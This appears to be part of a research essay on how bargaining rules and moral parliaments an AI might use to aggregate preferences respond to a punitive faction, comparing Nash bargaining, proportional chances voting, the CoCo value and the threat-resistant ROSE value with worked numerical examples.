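Since any rule that respects a party's right to refuse will be sensitive to the fallback, the designer should also test whether a faction could worsen it. This means changing the facts from which the AI calculates the baseline:

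- If the punishers imprison the target at s = 2 the day before the talks, a baseline set by the present state of affairs raises the punishment from 0 to 2.
- If someone invents a punishment ten times as severe, the random-dictator baseline raises it from 4.95 to about 49.5.
- If the punishers acquire weapons that increase their chance of winning a costless fight from 50% to 90%, the conflict baseline raises it from 2.5 to 4.5.
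- If they injure the target so badly that he or she can't survive alone, a simple version of Gauthier's absence test raises it from 0 to 0.99 under Nash bargaining.

When the fallback is everyone's death, the Nash punishment stays at 0.89 under all of these changes. It also stays constant, at zero, with a baseline of respected rights, provided the AI treats the imprisonment and the injury as violations to undo before bargaining begins.

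## Running a moral parliament

The bargaining rules in earlier sections are formulas that give an answer from the utilities and the disagreement point. A moral parliament is a procedure in which delegates negotiate and vote, so a punitive bloc's success depends partly on how the parliament turns votes into a decision.

### From seats to a decision

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) fills in the details of Bostrom's proposal, which gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to its probability. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, a method known as proportional chances voting.

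In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a view that forbids eating pork. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, which is few delegates' favourite but which none of them strongly opposes.

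The lottery gives delegates a reason to look for such compromises. Under majority rule, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49, but in the lottery every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority can gain by winning over a small party.

A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. Bostrom, like Newberry and Ord, avoids this by having the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord admit that real politicians would eventually notice, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

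The trick can lead a majority to accept some punishment to avoid a more severe one that was never going to happen. Suppose 15 of 100 delegates have the punishers' usual utility of 1 + 0.1s. The other 85 find severe punishment disproportionately bad, so their utility is 1 − 0.04s². A 15% chance of s = 5 would lower the expected utility of each of the 85 by 0.15, so they would prefer any certain punishment below about 1.9. The punishers prefer any certain punishment above 0.75 to their 15% chance. Both sides might therefore vote for s = 1.5, which would win unanimously. Without a deal, the vote would have been 85 to 15 against any punishment.

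This mechanism produces the worst case in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, where a tiny group of fanatics wants to create a hell for everyone else, whom they call heretics. The heretics' delegates accept a lesser punishment to remove the small chance of the greatest one an AI can devise. The worse that greatest punishment is, the worse the lesser one they will accept. Telling the delegates the truth would prevent this, but then any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

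Cederborg instead suggests changing which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about a person only if the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of counting it. The fanatics' delegates would then have no preference for punishment to represent, and the heretics would not need to make concessions to avoid it. The AI would still need to recognise concern for well-being, which is hard because some fanatics sincerely believe that suffering saves the sinner.

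### What the rules say about threats

Bostrom's original post doesn't mention threats. In a later comment, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces, Bostrom says that the delegates "should not engage in blackmail etc." but that he and Ord haven't fully specified this rule. Newberry and Ord's paper has no rule about threats.

Participants in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion noted that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important so that others would give it something in return for its vote. One participant suggested replacing intelligent delegates with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals, since a superintelligent AI's delegates might think of tactics that nobody had foreseen.

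A ban on blackmail wouldn't have stopped the 15 punishers. They vote for s = 5 because they want it, and would do so even if nobody offered them anything. The fanatics in Cederborg's case are sincere too.

### Parliaments of theories and parliaments of people

Newberry and Ord's parliament represents one person's uncertainty. If that person decides the arguments for retribution are bad, the retributive theory loses seats. In a parliament of real groups, seats depend on how many people hold a view, so a punitive faction keeps its seats however bad its arguments are.

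John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, favours giving everyone a say in what advanced AI does. John calls this a "real life moral parliament" and argues that it hedges against a wrong moral theory taking control. But groups can also want things that have little to do with finding the right theory, such as revenge on a particular enemy.

Nobody represents the target of a punishment in a parliament of theories, so the target is protected only if some theory counts against the punishment, whereas the target can have a seat in a parliament of people. But one seat in 101 does little for the target, whether the parliament decides by lottery or by majority vote.

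The pretend lottery is also harder to defend when the delegates represent real people. An AI could hide from simulated delegates how it counts their votes, but the people they represent could read the design and might reasonably object that their delegates had accepted a punishment to avoid a lottery that didn't exist.

### How 15 seats can hold a third of the power

Suppose farmers have 45 seats, builders 40 and punishers 15, and a motion needs 51 votes. The farmers want a piece of land for crops and the builders want it for houses. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together.

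The Shapley–Shubik index measures a bloc's power by how often it is pivotal. The blocs join a coalition one at a time, and the pivotal bloc is the one that brings it to at least 51 votes. The three blocs can join in six different orders, and each is pivotal in two of them. By this measure, the punishers have a third of the power with 15% of the seats.

The punishers can trade their votes for more punishment. Suppose each farmer or builder gains 0.3 if their own plan wins and loses 0.01 per unit of punishment. If the builders offer the punishers s = 1 in return for their support, the farmers will offer s = 2, because one more unit of punishment harms them much less than losing the land. The builders can then offer s = 3, and the bidding continues up to s = 5.

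Stronger compassion might not stop this. If each unit of punishment lowered the utility of the farmers and the builders by 0.1, each bloc would still prefer raising the bid to losing the land and having nearly as much punishment anyway. The winner would have a utility of 0.8, compared with 1 if it had no land and there were no punishment. The two large blocs could do better by agreeing to toss a coin for the land and reject all punishment, which would give each an average utility of 1.15. But the punishers could then offer either bloc a certain win in exchange for a small punishment, so the agreement would hold only if the parliament enforced it.

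Proportional chances voting removes the threshold that makes the punishers' 15 votes valuable. Without deals, the punishers have a 15% chance of s = 5. Even if the farmers promised to vote for full punishment in return for support on the land, the builders would keep a 40% chance of getting their houses with no punishment. The pretend lottery takes this protection away, because the farmers' and punishers' 60 votes would win outright.

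Majority rule also allows two blocs to shut out the third permanently. In the *Polymath-style attack* discussion, a participant in two Boston workshops describes a parliament that can vote to build a more powerful AI representing only some of its members. The members the AI would represent will all vote to build it. Workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this, and a special rule for building successors would need a definition without loopholes.

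The lottery might help, since each delegate has a reason to support a ban on such proposals before knowing who would make the first one. A faction that expected to go first might oppose the ban. If the builders and punishers shut out the farmers, any farmer the punishers hated would be as exposed as a target without a seat.

### Buying punishment with votes

To isolate what the punishers must give up to get punishment, suppose the other 85 seats form a single bloc and the target has no seat. The parliament must also decide who controls a public fund. Control is worth 0.2 to each of the 85 others and 0.02 to each punisher.

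Without a deal, the others have an 85% chance of taking the fund and preventing punishment. The punishers have a 15% chance of taking it and imposing s = 5, so the average punishment is 0.75. If the punishers give up their chance at the fund, each of the others gains 0.03. That gain would offset three more units of punishment if they each lose 0.01 per unit, but only 0.3 more units if they each lose 0.1.

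The table shows the deal that Nash bargaining selects when it starts from this lottery and counts every delegate as a party.

| Loss to each of the others per unit of punishment | Average punishment | Who gets the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | Punishers |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | Others |
| 0.01 | 1.23 | Others |
| 0.002 | 3.03 | Others |
| 0.001 | 5 | Others |

The punishers do best when the others hardly care about the target. At a loss of 0.001 per unit, the punishers trade a 15% chance of controlling a fund they barely want for certain full punishment. When the others care a great deal, as in the top row, the others give up the whole fund to reduce the punishment slightly. The punishers then profit from wanting to hurt someone, even though they get less of the punishment they want.

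### Settling issues separately or together

These trades are possible only if the parliament decides about the fund and the punishment together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model shows how much this matters. In their model, the parties are moral theories, each weighted in the Nash product by its probability, so dividing retributivism into several versions gives it no advantage.

They prove that if there are only two options, and each theory starts from the option it considers worse, the solution is a lottery in which each theory's favourite has a chance equal to that theory's probability. So someone who gave 15% probability to a theory demanding s = 5, and 85% to one demanding no punishment, would impose full punishment with a probability of 15%. Starting from the random-dictator point gives the same answer, because no other lottery is better for both theories.

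When there are several issues, a bargain can favour each theory on the issue that matters most to it. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters most. If she decides each issue separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she decides them together, she lets the two die and funds the work on preventing extinction, which scores 9 on both.

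A retributive theory gains from joint decisions in the same way. In the public fund example, separate votes keep the average punishment at 0.75, while joint bargaining can raise it to 5. But separate votes also prevent the delegates who care most about the target from trading concessions on other issues for a lower punishment. Newberry and Ord add that deciding issues separately can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available sequence. Deciding everything at once avoids this but is too complicated for a person to do.

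The disagreement point can matter even more than the number of issues. Suppose the 85% theory has utility 1 − 0.01s and the retributive theory has 1 + 0.1s. If a breakdown means everyone's death, which both theories value at 0, a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies full punishment, even though the retributive theory has a probability of only 15%. This is because a breakdown would be terrible according to the other theory, while punishment lowers that theory's utility only slightly. If the disagreement point were random dictatorship instead, the retributive theory would get only a 15% chance of full punishment.

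Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that their model can rank a compromise and a gamble as equally good. If utilities are linear, a certain punishment of s = 0.75 is as good as a 15% chance of s = 5. They doubt that people who like to split a donation between two charities would be just as happy to let a coin toss decide which charity gets the whole sum.

### The moral marketplace

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a market-based version of bargaining. Each theory receives a share of the person's money equal to its probability and can spend it as it likes. Theories sign contracts only when they all gain. If they can't agree, each spends its own share, and this is the disagreement point.

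In one example, Jane thinks it equally likely that creating happy people is good and that creating anyone is wrong. If each theory determined how half her savings were spent, half would go to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. According to both theories, it would be better to spend all the money on bed nets against malaria, so that is what Jane should do.

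A retributive theory could lose its share in a similar way. Suppose it has 15% of the money and favours a campaign for harsher sentences, while a theory with the other 85% favours a campaign for milder ones. With the same relative values as in Jane's case, the Nash solution allocates nothing to the harsh campaign, about two-thirds of the money to the mild one and about a third to bed nets. If no other theory places enough value on opposing the harsh campaign, the retributive theory's 15% goes to that campaign.

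Some decisions can't be divided the way money can. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery to choose which theory decides, with each theory's chance equal to its probability. They consider someone who is 10% confident in a theory that requires pushing a man, George, in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. The theories have nothing to trade, so George has a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

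They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option was most likely to win. This would save George, and it would protect a target from a retributive theory that has a probability of 15%. But if the theories had already agreed on a milder, guaranteed punishment to avoid the lottery, the target would still receive it, just as under Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that bargaining resists fanaticism, where an improbable theory takes over by claiming enormous stakes. The Nash solution ignores the scale of a theory's utilities, and every party has to find the result acceptable. This prevents a theory from gaining influence by exaggerating its stakes, but it doesn't stop Cederborg's fanatics, whose influence comes from how much everyone else fears the punishment. To be acceptable, a result only has to leave each party at least as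 well off as it would be without a deal, and for the heretics, having no deal includes a chance of the worst punishment.

They answer Jenny's problem by treating everything a person can decide at one time as a single decision. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, but nobody can plan a whole life in one sitting. This seems a sensible rule for people. But a powerful AI might be able to decide about everything at once, and under the rule a punitive bloc could then trade on every possible issue.

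### Parliaments that people have built

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for dividing money among charitable projects. Users assign a weight to each worldview, and the tool scores the projects by each worldview's standards. Users then choose a procedure, such as approval voting or Nash bargaining, to turn the scores into a decision.

The choice of procedure can change the result completely. In one example, equally represented worldviews divide a budget among four recipients, including chickens, fish and shrimp. Nash bargaining moves the fish's share to the other three. A rule that helps the worst-off worldview gives everything to chickens, while ranked-choice voting selects shrimp.

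In the 2025 discussion of deep democracy, someone who had helped build a parliament with Nash bargaining reported that the results were very sensitive to the disagreement point. If each worldview could spend its own share of the budget when no deal was reached, deals were rare, because most worldviews already had a project that suited them. A neutral disagreement point of zero produced more compromises, but many worldviews would rather have had their own share.

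The developer gave an example with two options. Compared with the present, option A is worth 2 to one worldview and 10 to another, while option B is worth 4 and 6, so B has the larger product, 24 against 20. Compared with the worst possible outcome, A is worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8, so A wins easily. The first worldview loses nearly all its influence because the worst outcome is so bad by its standards. The target loses influence in the same way when bargaining starts from each party's worst outcome.

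These experiments provide little evidence about punitive factions. The worldviews were used to choose among charities, and none of them required anyone to suffer. The tool also calculates its delegates' scores by formula, so the delegates can't invent threats. Delegates played by language models might, so a designer would have to test them separately.

### Changing the size of the punitive bloc

A designer can look for hidden thresholds by rerunning the parliament with different numbers of seats for the punishers. In the table, the farmers always have five more seats than the builders, and nobody makes deals. The largest-bloc column assumes a single vote in which the farmers and builders each support a plan of their own that includes no punishment. The last column leaves out the dispute over land and assumes that each farmer and builder loses 0.01 per unit of punishment.

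| Punishers' seats | Power under majority rule | Average punishment with proportional chances | Punishment if the largest bloc wins | Nash punishment if a breakdown means death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 0.55 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0 | 5 |
| 37 | 1/3 | 1.85 | 5 | 5 |
| 51 | 1 | 2.55 | 5 | 5 |

Under majority rule, four extra seats raise the punishers' share of power from zero to a third, and the next 42 don't raise it any further. If the parliament allowed deals, those four seats could be enough to get full punishment, because the farmers and builders could bid against each other for the punishers' votes.

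Under proportional chances voting, the average punishment rises without jumps, by 0.05 per seat. The method still isn't safe, because with a real lottery even three seats give the target a 3% chance of full punishment.

Under Nash bargaining, the punishment rises from 0 to 5 as the punishers go from about 9 seats to 14. The US, UK and Pakistani survey figures on eternal punishment fall in that range. If real punishers resembled the invented ones, counting 14% of people as punishers instead of 11% could raise the punishment from 2.1 to 5.

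## Making the rule resist threats

Under most of the rules discussed so far, a faction does better if it can worsen the target's fallback. A designer can prevent this by fixing the fallback on moral grounds, as described earlier, or by choosing a rule under which the ability to hurt people gives a faction no advantage. In the best-known theories of threats, however, that ability is part of a party's strength.

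### Letting each side choose its threat

Nash's original solution takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends it to cases where each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Both sides first declare a threat. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the usual product determines the settlement. Each side therefore picks the threat that will improve its settlement, even one it would hate to carry out.

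The model assumes that nobody can back down. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), a seminar held for Nash's Nobel Prize, John Harsanyi explains that players in Nash's cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Abreu and Pearce find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly.

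In the running example, suppose the hundred punishers bargain as one side and threaten full punishment (s = 5). Full punishment is on the Pareto frontier, so no deal could make both sides better off than they would be if the threat were carried out, and the settlement is full punishment.

Threats also work when nobody wants to carry them out. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes two players who can share 6 if the first player cooperates. The first player would directly earn only 1 or 2 of it, but can threaten to leave both with nothing. If they can pay each other, Nash's model gives them 3 each. If the second player could ensure that the first would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, the first would get 2.5 and the second 3.5.

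When the players can pay each other, the calculation is simple. Let M be the largest total the two players can achieve, and let D be the largest lead the first player can guarantee over the second. The first player gets (M + D)/2 and the second gets (M − D)/2.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same numbers by splitting a game into two imaginary ones. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their payoffs. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, is the best result of the first game plus the result of the second.

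Their example has two hot-dog vendors. The airport has 80 customers and the beach has 200, and vendors who choose the same place share its customers equally. The stronger vendor makes $3 per customer and the weaker one $1. They earn the most together, $680, if the stronger vendor takes the beach and the weaker one the airport. In the competitive game both go to the beach, where they would earn $300 and $100. The CoCo value splits the $680 equally, then adds half of the $200 difference to the stronger vendor's share and subtracts it from the weaker one's. The stronger vendor gets 340 + 100 = $440 and the weaker one 340 − 100 = $240. Since the weaker vendor earns only $80 at the airport, the stronger one pays it the other $160.

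Harsanyi extended Nash's model to many players in 1963. Each possible coalition has a largest lead it could guarantee over everyone else, and a player's value is an average of these leads over the coalitions that include the player. Harsanyi's general solution also covers games without money, and it gives the same result as ordinary Nash bargaining when the players must all agree or accept a fixed fallback.

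Kohlberg and Neyman apply the many-player version to an official who can approve or reject n projects only as a group. Each project is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to the official. For large n, the official's value is about n/4. If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% of the total between them, and if many must approve, they get nearly all of it. Someone who could take 1 from each of a hundred people or from none of them, without losing anything either way, would be in the same position as the single official and would receive about 25.

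### Why these solutions reward weapons

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only solution for two players that satisfies five axioms. Four of them say that:

- the players' values add up to the largest possible total;
- a player who comes out ahead in every outcome gets the larger value;
- adding a constant to someone's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value;
- adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.

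Under the fifth axiom, an extra strategy can't lower a player's value. Treutlein lists a similar axiom from Nash's 1953 paper, under which restricting a player's strategies can't raise that player's value.

Together, the five axioms force the arbiter to reward weapons, so a threat-resistant rule has to give up at least one axiom. The fifth seems reasonable, though, and Kalai and Kalai think it natural for an arbiter to reward people for revealing their options, or at least not to punish them.

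One defence of bargaining solutions based on threats is that they look ugly only because we forget what already restrains people. Empathy is part of people's utilities, so carrying out a cruel threat would lower most people's own utility. Moral rules are also a kind of settlement, and a bargain based on threats assumes that everyone has abandoned it. This may be a good reply for human society, but it doesn't help someone whose enemies feel no empathy. An AI that recalculated everyone's share from threats would also be abandoning the settlement that the defence relies on.

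Kohlberg and Neyman suggest a safer use for the official's value, which is to measure how much the official might collect in bribes and so help a government design penalties that deter bribery. An AI could likewise calculate how much a faction might extort without giving the faction that amount.

### A payment for not being hurt

The simplest test of a rule has one faction and one target. If the faction punishes the target, the faction gains k and the target loses c; otherwise both stay at 0. The target's only move is to pay the faction. All amounts are in a currency that both value equally.

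If k is less than c, the largest total is 0, because punishing does more harm than good. The largest lead the faction can guarantee is k + c, so the CoCo value gives it (k + c)/2.

The ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value gives the faction k, which is what the faction could gain by simply doing what it likes best.

| Faction's gain from punishing (k) | Target's loss (c) | Target pays under CoCo | Target pays under ROSE |
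|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

A punishment ten times as painful raises the CoCo payment by 2.7 in both halves of the table and leaves the ROSE payment unchanged. Under CoCo, even a faction that doesn't enjoy punishing has a reason to invent worse punishments.

### Deriving the ROSE value from five axioms

In this simple case, ROSE is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. The outcome must be efficient. Every party must get at least its maximin value, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Adding a redundant option must not change the result. The faction must not gain by losing options. The last axiom, which expresses resistance to threats, requires the result to stay the same if the parties receive buttons that only destroy others' utility, without reducing the presser's own.

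Suppose k = 0.2 and c = 6. The proof begins with a different game and changes it into this one.

1. The faction can refrain, or it can press a button that transfers 0.2 from the target to itself. It can guarantee itself 0.2, the target can't lose more than 0.2, and the total is always 0. The only possible result is 0.2 for the faction and −0.2 for the target.
2. Now give the faction buttons that destroy utility. By the threat axiom, the result doesn't change.
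3. Add the option to punish, which gives the faction 0.2 and the target −6. The faction could already produce this outcome by making the transfer and destroying another 5.8 of the target's utility. The option is redundant, so the result still doesn't change.
4. Remove the transfer button and the destructive buttons. This leaves the original game. The faction has lost options, so it can't get more than 0.2, but it can still guarantee 0.2 by punishing. Efficiency keeps the total at 0, so the target gets −0.2.

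If the punishment cost the target 60 instead of 6, the only change would be in step 3, where the faction would destroy 59.8.

A more obvious way to ignore threats is to assume that, without a deal, the faction will do whatever it likes best, and then split the gains from there equally. But then a small change in the faction's preferences can cause a large jump in what it receives. With c = 6, a faction that slightly dislikes punishing would refrain anyway and get nothing, while one that slightly enjoys it would punish without a deal, so splitting the gains from stopping it would give the faction just over 3. ROSE avoids this jump because the amount the faction receives rises from zero at the same rate as its enjoyment of punishing.

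### Moving in a random order

When both sides have real choices, the two-player ROSE value is an average over who moves first. The first mover commits to an action and assumes that the other side will respond in its own interest. It can also compensate the other side just enough to choose a response that is better for both sides jointly. Its extractable surplus is the most it can secure this way. The second mover then proposes the best plan overall, guarantees the first mover that surplus, and keeps the rest.

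In the vendors' case, suppose the stronger vendor moves first and commits to the beach. The weaker vendor would earn $100 by following but only $80 at the airport, so a $20 payment is enough to send the weaker vendor to the airport. The stronger vendor then keeps $580 and the weaker gets $100.

If the weaker vendor moves first and commits to the beach, the stronger vendor can earn $300 by following or $240 at the airport. The weaker vendor can therefore pay the stronger $60 to go to the airport, which leaves the weaker with $140. The stronger vendor then proposes that they swap places, which earns more in total, and guarantees the weaker vendor the same $140, keeping $540. The averages are $560 for the stronger vendor and $120 for the weaker.

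In general, if M is the largest total and E₁ and E₂ are the extractable surpluses, player 1 gets

(M + E₁ − E₂) / 2.

This is the CoCo formula with a different contest. CoCo compares how far each player can get ahead of the other, while ROSE compares how much each can gain from the other's cooperation. A button that destroys the target's utility lowers both the total the two sides can reach and what the target could get alone by the same amount, so it doesn't increase the surplus the faction can extract.

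Under ROSE, people who help others can receive little in return. Suppose a baker has finished a loaf and can give it to a customer or throw it away. Throwing it away is worth nothing to the baker, so under ROSE the baker receives at most a token payment, while under CoCo the baker receives half of what the loaf is worth to the customer. If they negotiate before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, the baker recovers the dollar under ROSE but makes no profit.

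The result changes if the model lets the baker name a price and the customer name a limit. Each can then make demands when moving first, and ROSE splits the loaf's value equally between them. A designer who uses ROSE therefore has to choose carefully which moves the model includes.

### More than two parties

The natural way to extend ROSE to many players is to follow Harsanyi and average over coalitions, treating each coalition and its opponents as two players. This can give someone less than they could guarantee alone. An example with several housemates and a bomb ruled this approach out. The bomb will destroy their house unless someone puts a dollar in it. It counts as a player with a utility of 0 if it explodes and −1 if it neither explodes nor gets any money. Everyone else would pay far more than a dollar to keep the house.

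In most pairs of opposing coalitions, both want to prevent the explosion. The one that includes the bomb bears the dollar's cost, so the bomb lowers the value of almost every coalition it joins. With nine housemates, its average contribution is −0.8. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it has no reason to accept −0.8 and blows up the house.

The final version puts all the players in a random order. Players near the front choose first, knowing how the later ones will respond, and can offer them just enough to cooperate. Each later player joins the group ahead, guarantees that group what it could already have secured, and keeps any extra value gained by enlarging it. A player's ROSE value is the average of what it receives across all the orders.

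Under this version, every player gets at least its maximin value and at most its best outcome in the game without payments. Both limits are 0 for the bomb, so the housemates pay it exactly a dollar. Both are also 0 for Kohlberg and Neyman's official, who would receive nothing instead of about n/4.

### What a punitive faction still gets

The bomb is a very mild punitive faction, because it prefers the explosion by a dollar's worth and receives a dollar to give it up. ROSE gives nothing for a pure threat but fully compensates a sincere punitive preference, provided that the compensation is a smaller loss than the punishment. Full compensation follows from the maximin axiom, because a faction that is free to punish can guarantee itself k, and no rule that respects the axiom can give it less.

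If k is greater than c, neither rule prevents the punishment. Suppose the faction gains 0.8 and the target loses 0.6. The largest total is now 0.2, which requires the punishment. Both CoCo and ROSE give the faction 0.8 and the target −0.6, with no compensation.

The hundred punishers are in this position. If the utilities in the running case were money, full punishment would gain them 50 in total and cost the target 5, so both rules would choose it. Against fewer than ten punishers, who bargain here as one party, the target pays to avoid it:

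| Punishers | Payment under CoCo | Payment under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.75 | 4.5 |

Resistance to threats matters most when the target faces one person with a powerful weapon. Against a large group that sincerely hates the target, the two rules give almost the same result. All these figures assume that the target has enough to pay with, which might not be true of a poor target.

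Paying people not to hurt someone they hate seems unjust even when the payment is small. It also gives the faction a reason to keep hating the target and to teach its children to do the same. (Pretending to hate someone would pay too, which is a problem for a later section.)

A designer could combine ROSE with one of the filters discussed earlier. Suppose k = 0.2 and c = 6, and the filter removes the faction's enjoyment of the punishment.

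| | CoCo | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| The faction's wish counts | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| A filter removes the wish | 3 | 0 |

The filter alone hardly helps, because the faction can still do the damage and CoCo grants it concessions for that ability. If ROSE is used without the filter, the faction still gets concessions for its hatred. Using ROSE with the filter eliminates these concessions, provided the filter recognises the hateful wish.

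Alternatively, the designer could forbid the faction to punish anyone without their consent. The faction's maximin value would then be 0, and the target would owe it nothing. A faction that gained 0.8 from hurting someone by 0.6 would have to compensate that person by between 0.6 and 0.8 in return for consent. Like the baseline of respected rights, this assumes a prior right not to be hurt.

### Threats that depend on what the target does

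The threat axiom covers harm that a party can add to any outcome, but not harm that applies to only some of the target's choices.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 0.6 to the target and 0.4 to a faction that doesn't enjoy hurting anyone. Normally the target would keep the land and the faction would get nothing. Now the faction learns to set a trap that lowers the target's payoff by 6 if the target keeps the land but does nothing if the target gives it up.

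If the faction moves first and sets the trap, the target's best response is to hand over the land. This guarantees the faction 0.4, which the target then pays it to keep the land. If the target moves first and commits to keeping the land, the trap gains the faction nothing. On average the faction gets 0.2 under ROSE, compared with 0.5 under CoCo. Making the trap ten times as painful wouldn't change either number, since the target can always give up the land.

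The reward is larger if the harm depends on payment. Suppose the model counts payments as moves, and the faction has a machine that hurts the target by 6 unless the target pays 6. The ROSE formula gives the faction 6 when it moves first and nothing when it moves second, for an average of 3, which is as much as CoCo gives for the plain threat. If the harm and the payment were both 60, a target who could afford it would pay 30 on average. ROSE therefore rewards automated blackmail, even though it gives nothing for the ability to hurt someone.

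If both sides developed such machines, whoever moved first would get everything they wanted. The ROSE value would then be close to the average result of tossing a coin to decide who wins outright.

Ignoring every threat of this kind would cause other problems. A homeowner who can defend a safe full of gold makes one of a burglar's options worse and leaves the rest unchanged, as the trap does. A baker who refuses to hand over a loaf without payment also makes the customer's outcome depend on paying. We think the homeowner and the baker are entitled to do this because we already have a view about who owns the gold and the bread. The ROSE formula doesn't take ownership into account, so it can't distinguish them from the blackmailer.

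The ROSE value's inventor has since reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### Bargaining without money

In the running case, the punishers and the target have no currency that everyone values equally, so ROSE uses an imaginary one. At any point on the Pareto frontier, the AI can measure how much one party must give up for another to gain a little, and use that as a local exchange rate. For two parties, a ROSE point is one where both have given up the same amount of this currency, compared with the most each could demand without making the other walk away.

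Suppose the punishers share a single seat, with utility 1 + 0.1s, and negotiate with the target. If the target would die without a deal, the punishers can demand an s as high as 1, and the target can demand one as low as 0. The exchange rate is constant along this frontier, so the ROSE point is halfway between these demands, at s = 0.5.

The table shows what happens as the target's fallback becomes worse while the faction's stays at 0. In the last two rows, the target's fallback is worse than any punishment the faction wants to inflict.

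| Target's fallback | Nash punishment | Kalai–Smorodinsky punishment | ROSE punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| −10 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 2.5 |
| −20 | 5 | 2.92 | 2.5 |

Once the fallback drops below −4, the ROSE punishment stops rising, because the faction could already demand full punishment and a worse fallback gives it nothing more to ask for. If two parties had settled on a ROSE point and then learned that failing to agree would mean their deaths, they would often have no reason to change the settlement.

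The exception is when the old fallback limited what one side could demand, and the target of punishment usually depends on such a limit. When the fallback is between 1 and −4, the ability to walk away keeps the faction from demanding full punishment, and each unit by which the fallback worsens adds half a unit to the ROSE punishment. The single-seat Nash solution, which is not designed to resist threats, gives no punishment anywhere in this range.

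ROSE also doesn't help against sincere punishers when the worst punishment becomes more severe. If the target can't refuse, and the AI discovers how to punish up to s = 50 instead of 5, the ROSE point moves from 2.5 to 25. ROSE guarantees both parties a result at least as good as a coin toss over who gets their favourite of the outcomes the other wouldn't walk away from. But the earlier objection to starting from a random dictator applies here too.

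A game can also have several ROSE points. In an earlier example, two parties chose among options worth 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.7, or 0 and 1 to them respectively, with lotteries allowed and a fallback of 0. One ROSE point gives both parties 0.7. Another gives the first party about 0.79 and the second 0.5, and a third reverses those numbers. The parties could bargain again over which point to choose. Each round should narrow the dispute, but nobody in the discussion of the proposal proved that it would, and a stubborn party might hold out for its favourite point.

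There is no general proof that a ROSE point exists in games without money. The usual argument for solutions of this kind requires that a party keep some value even when the exchange rate gives its utility almost no weight, because it can still help others. ROSE gives such a party only enough to obtain its help, and that amount shrinks to zero. It is also unknown how ROSE bargaining would treat a hundred punishers with separate seats.

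### Other ways to make threats less useful

Economists have compared bargaining rules by how much they encourage people to arm themselves. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that claim the same land. Each can spend its resources on production or on guns, which improve its chance of winning a fight. The two sides then divide the land by a known rule instead of fighting.

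One rule equally splits the gains over the expected result of a fight. Another, called equal sacrifice, makes both sides give up the same amount from the best deal they could hope for. Guns directly increase a side's share under the first rule, but under equal sacrifice they only reduce what the opponent can hope for. When the two sides are alike, both buy fewer guns and end up better off under equal sacrifice than under the first rule, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls in between. If they are very different and the land matters little, no rule is best for both. A ROSE point also requires equal sacrifice, measured in the imaginary currency.

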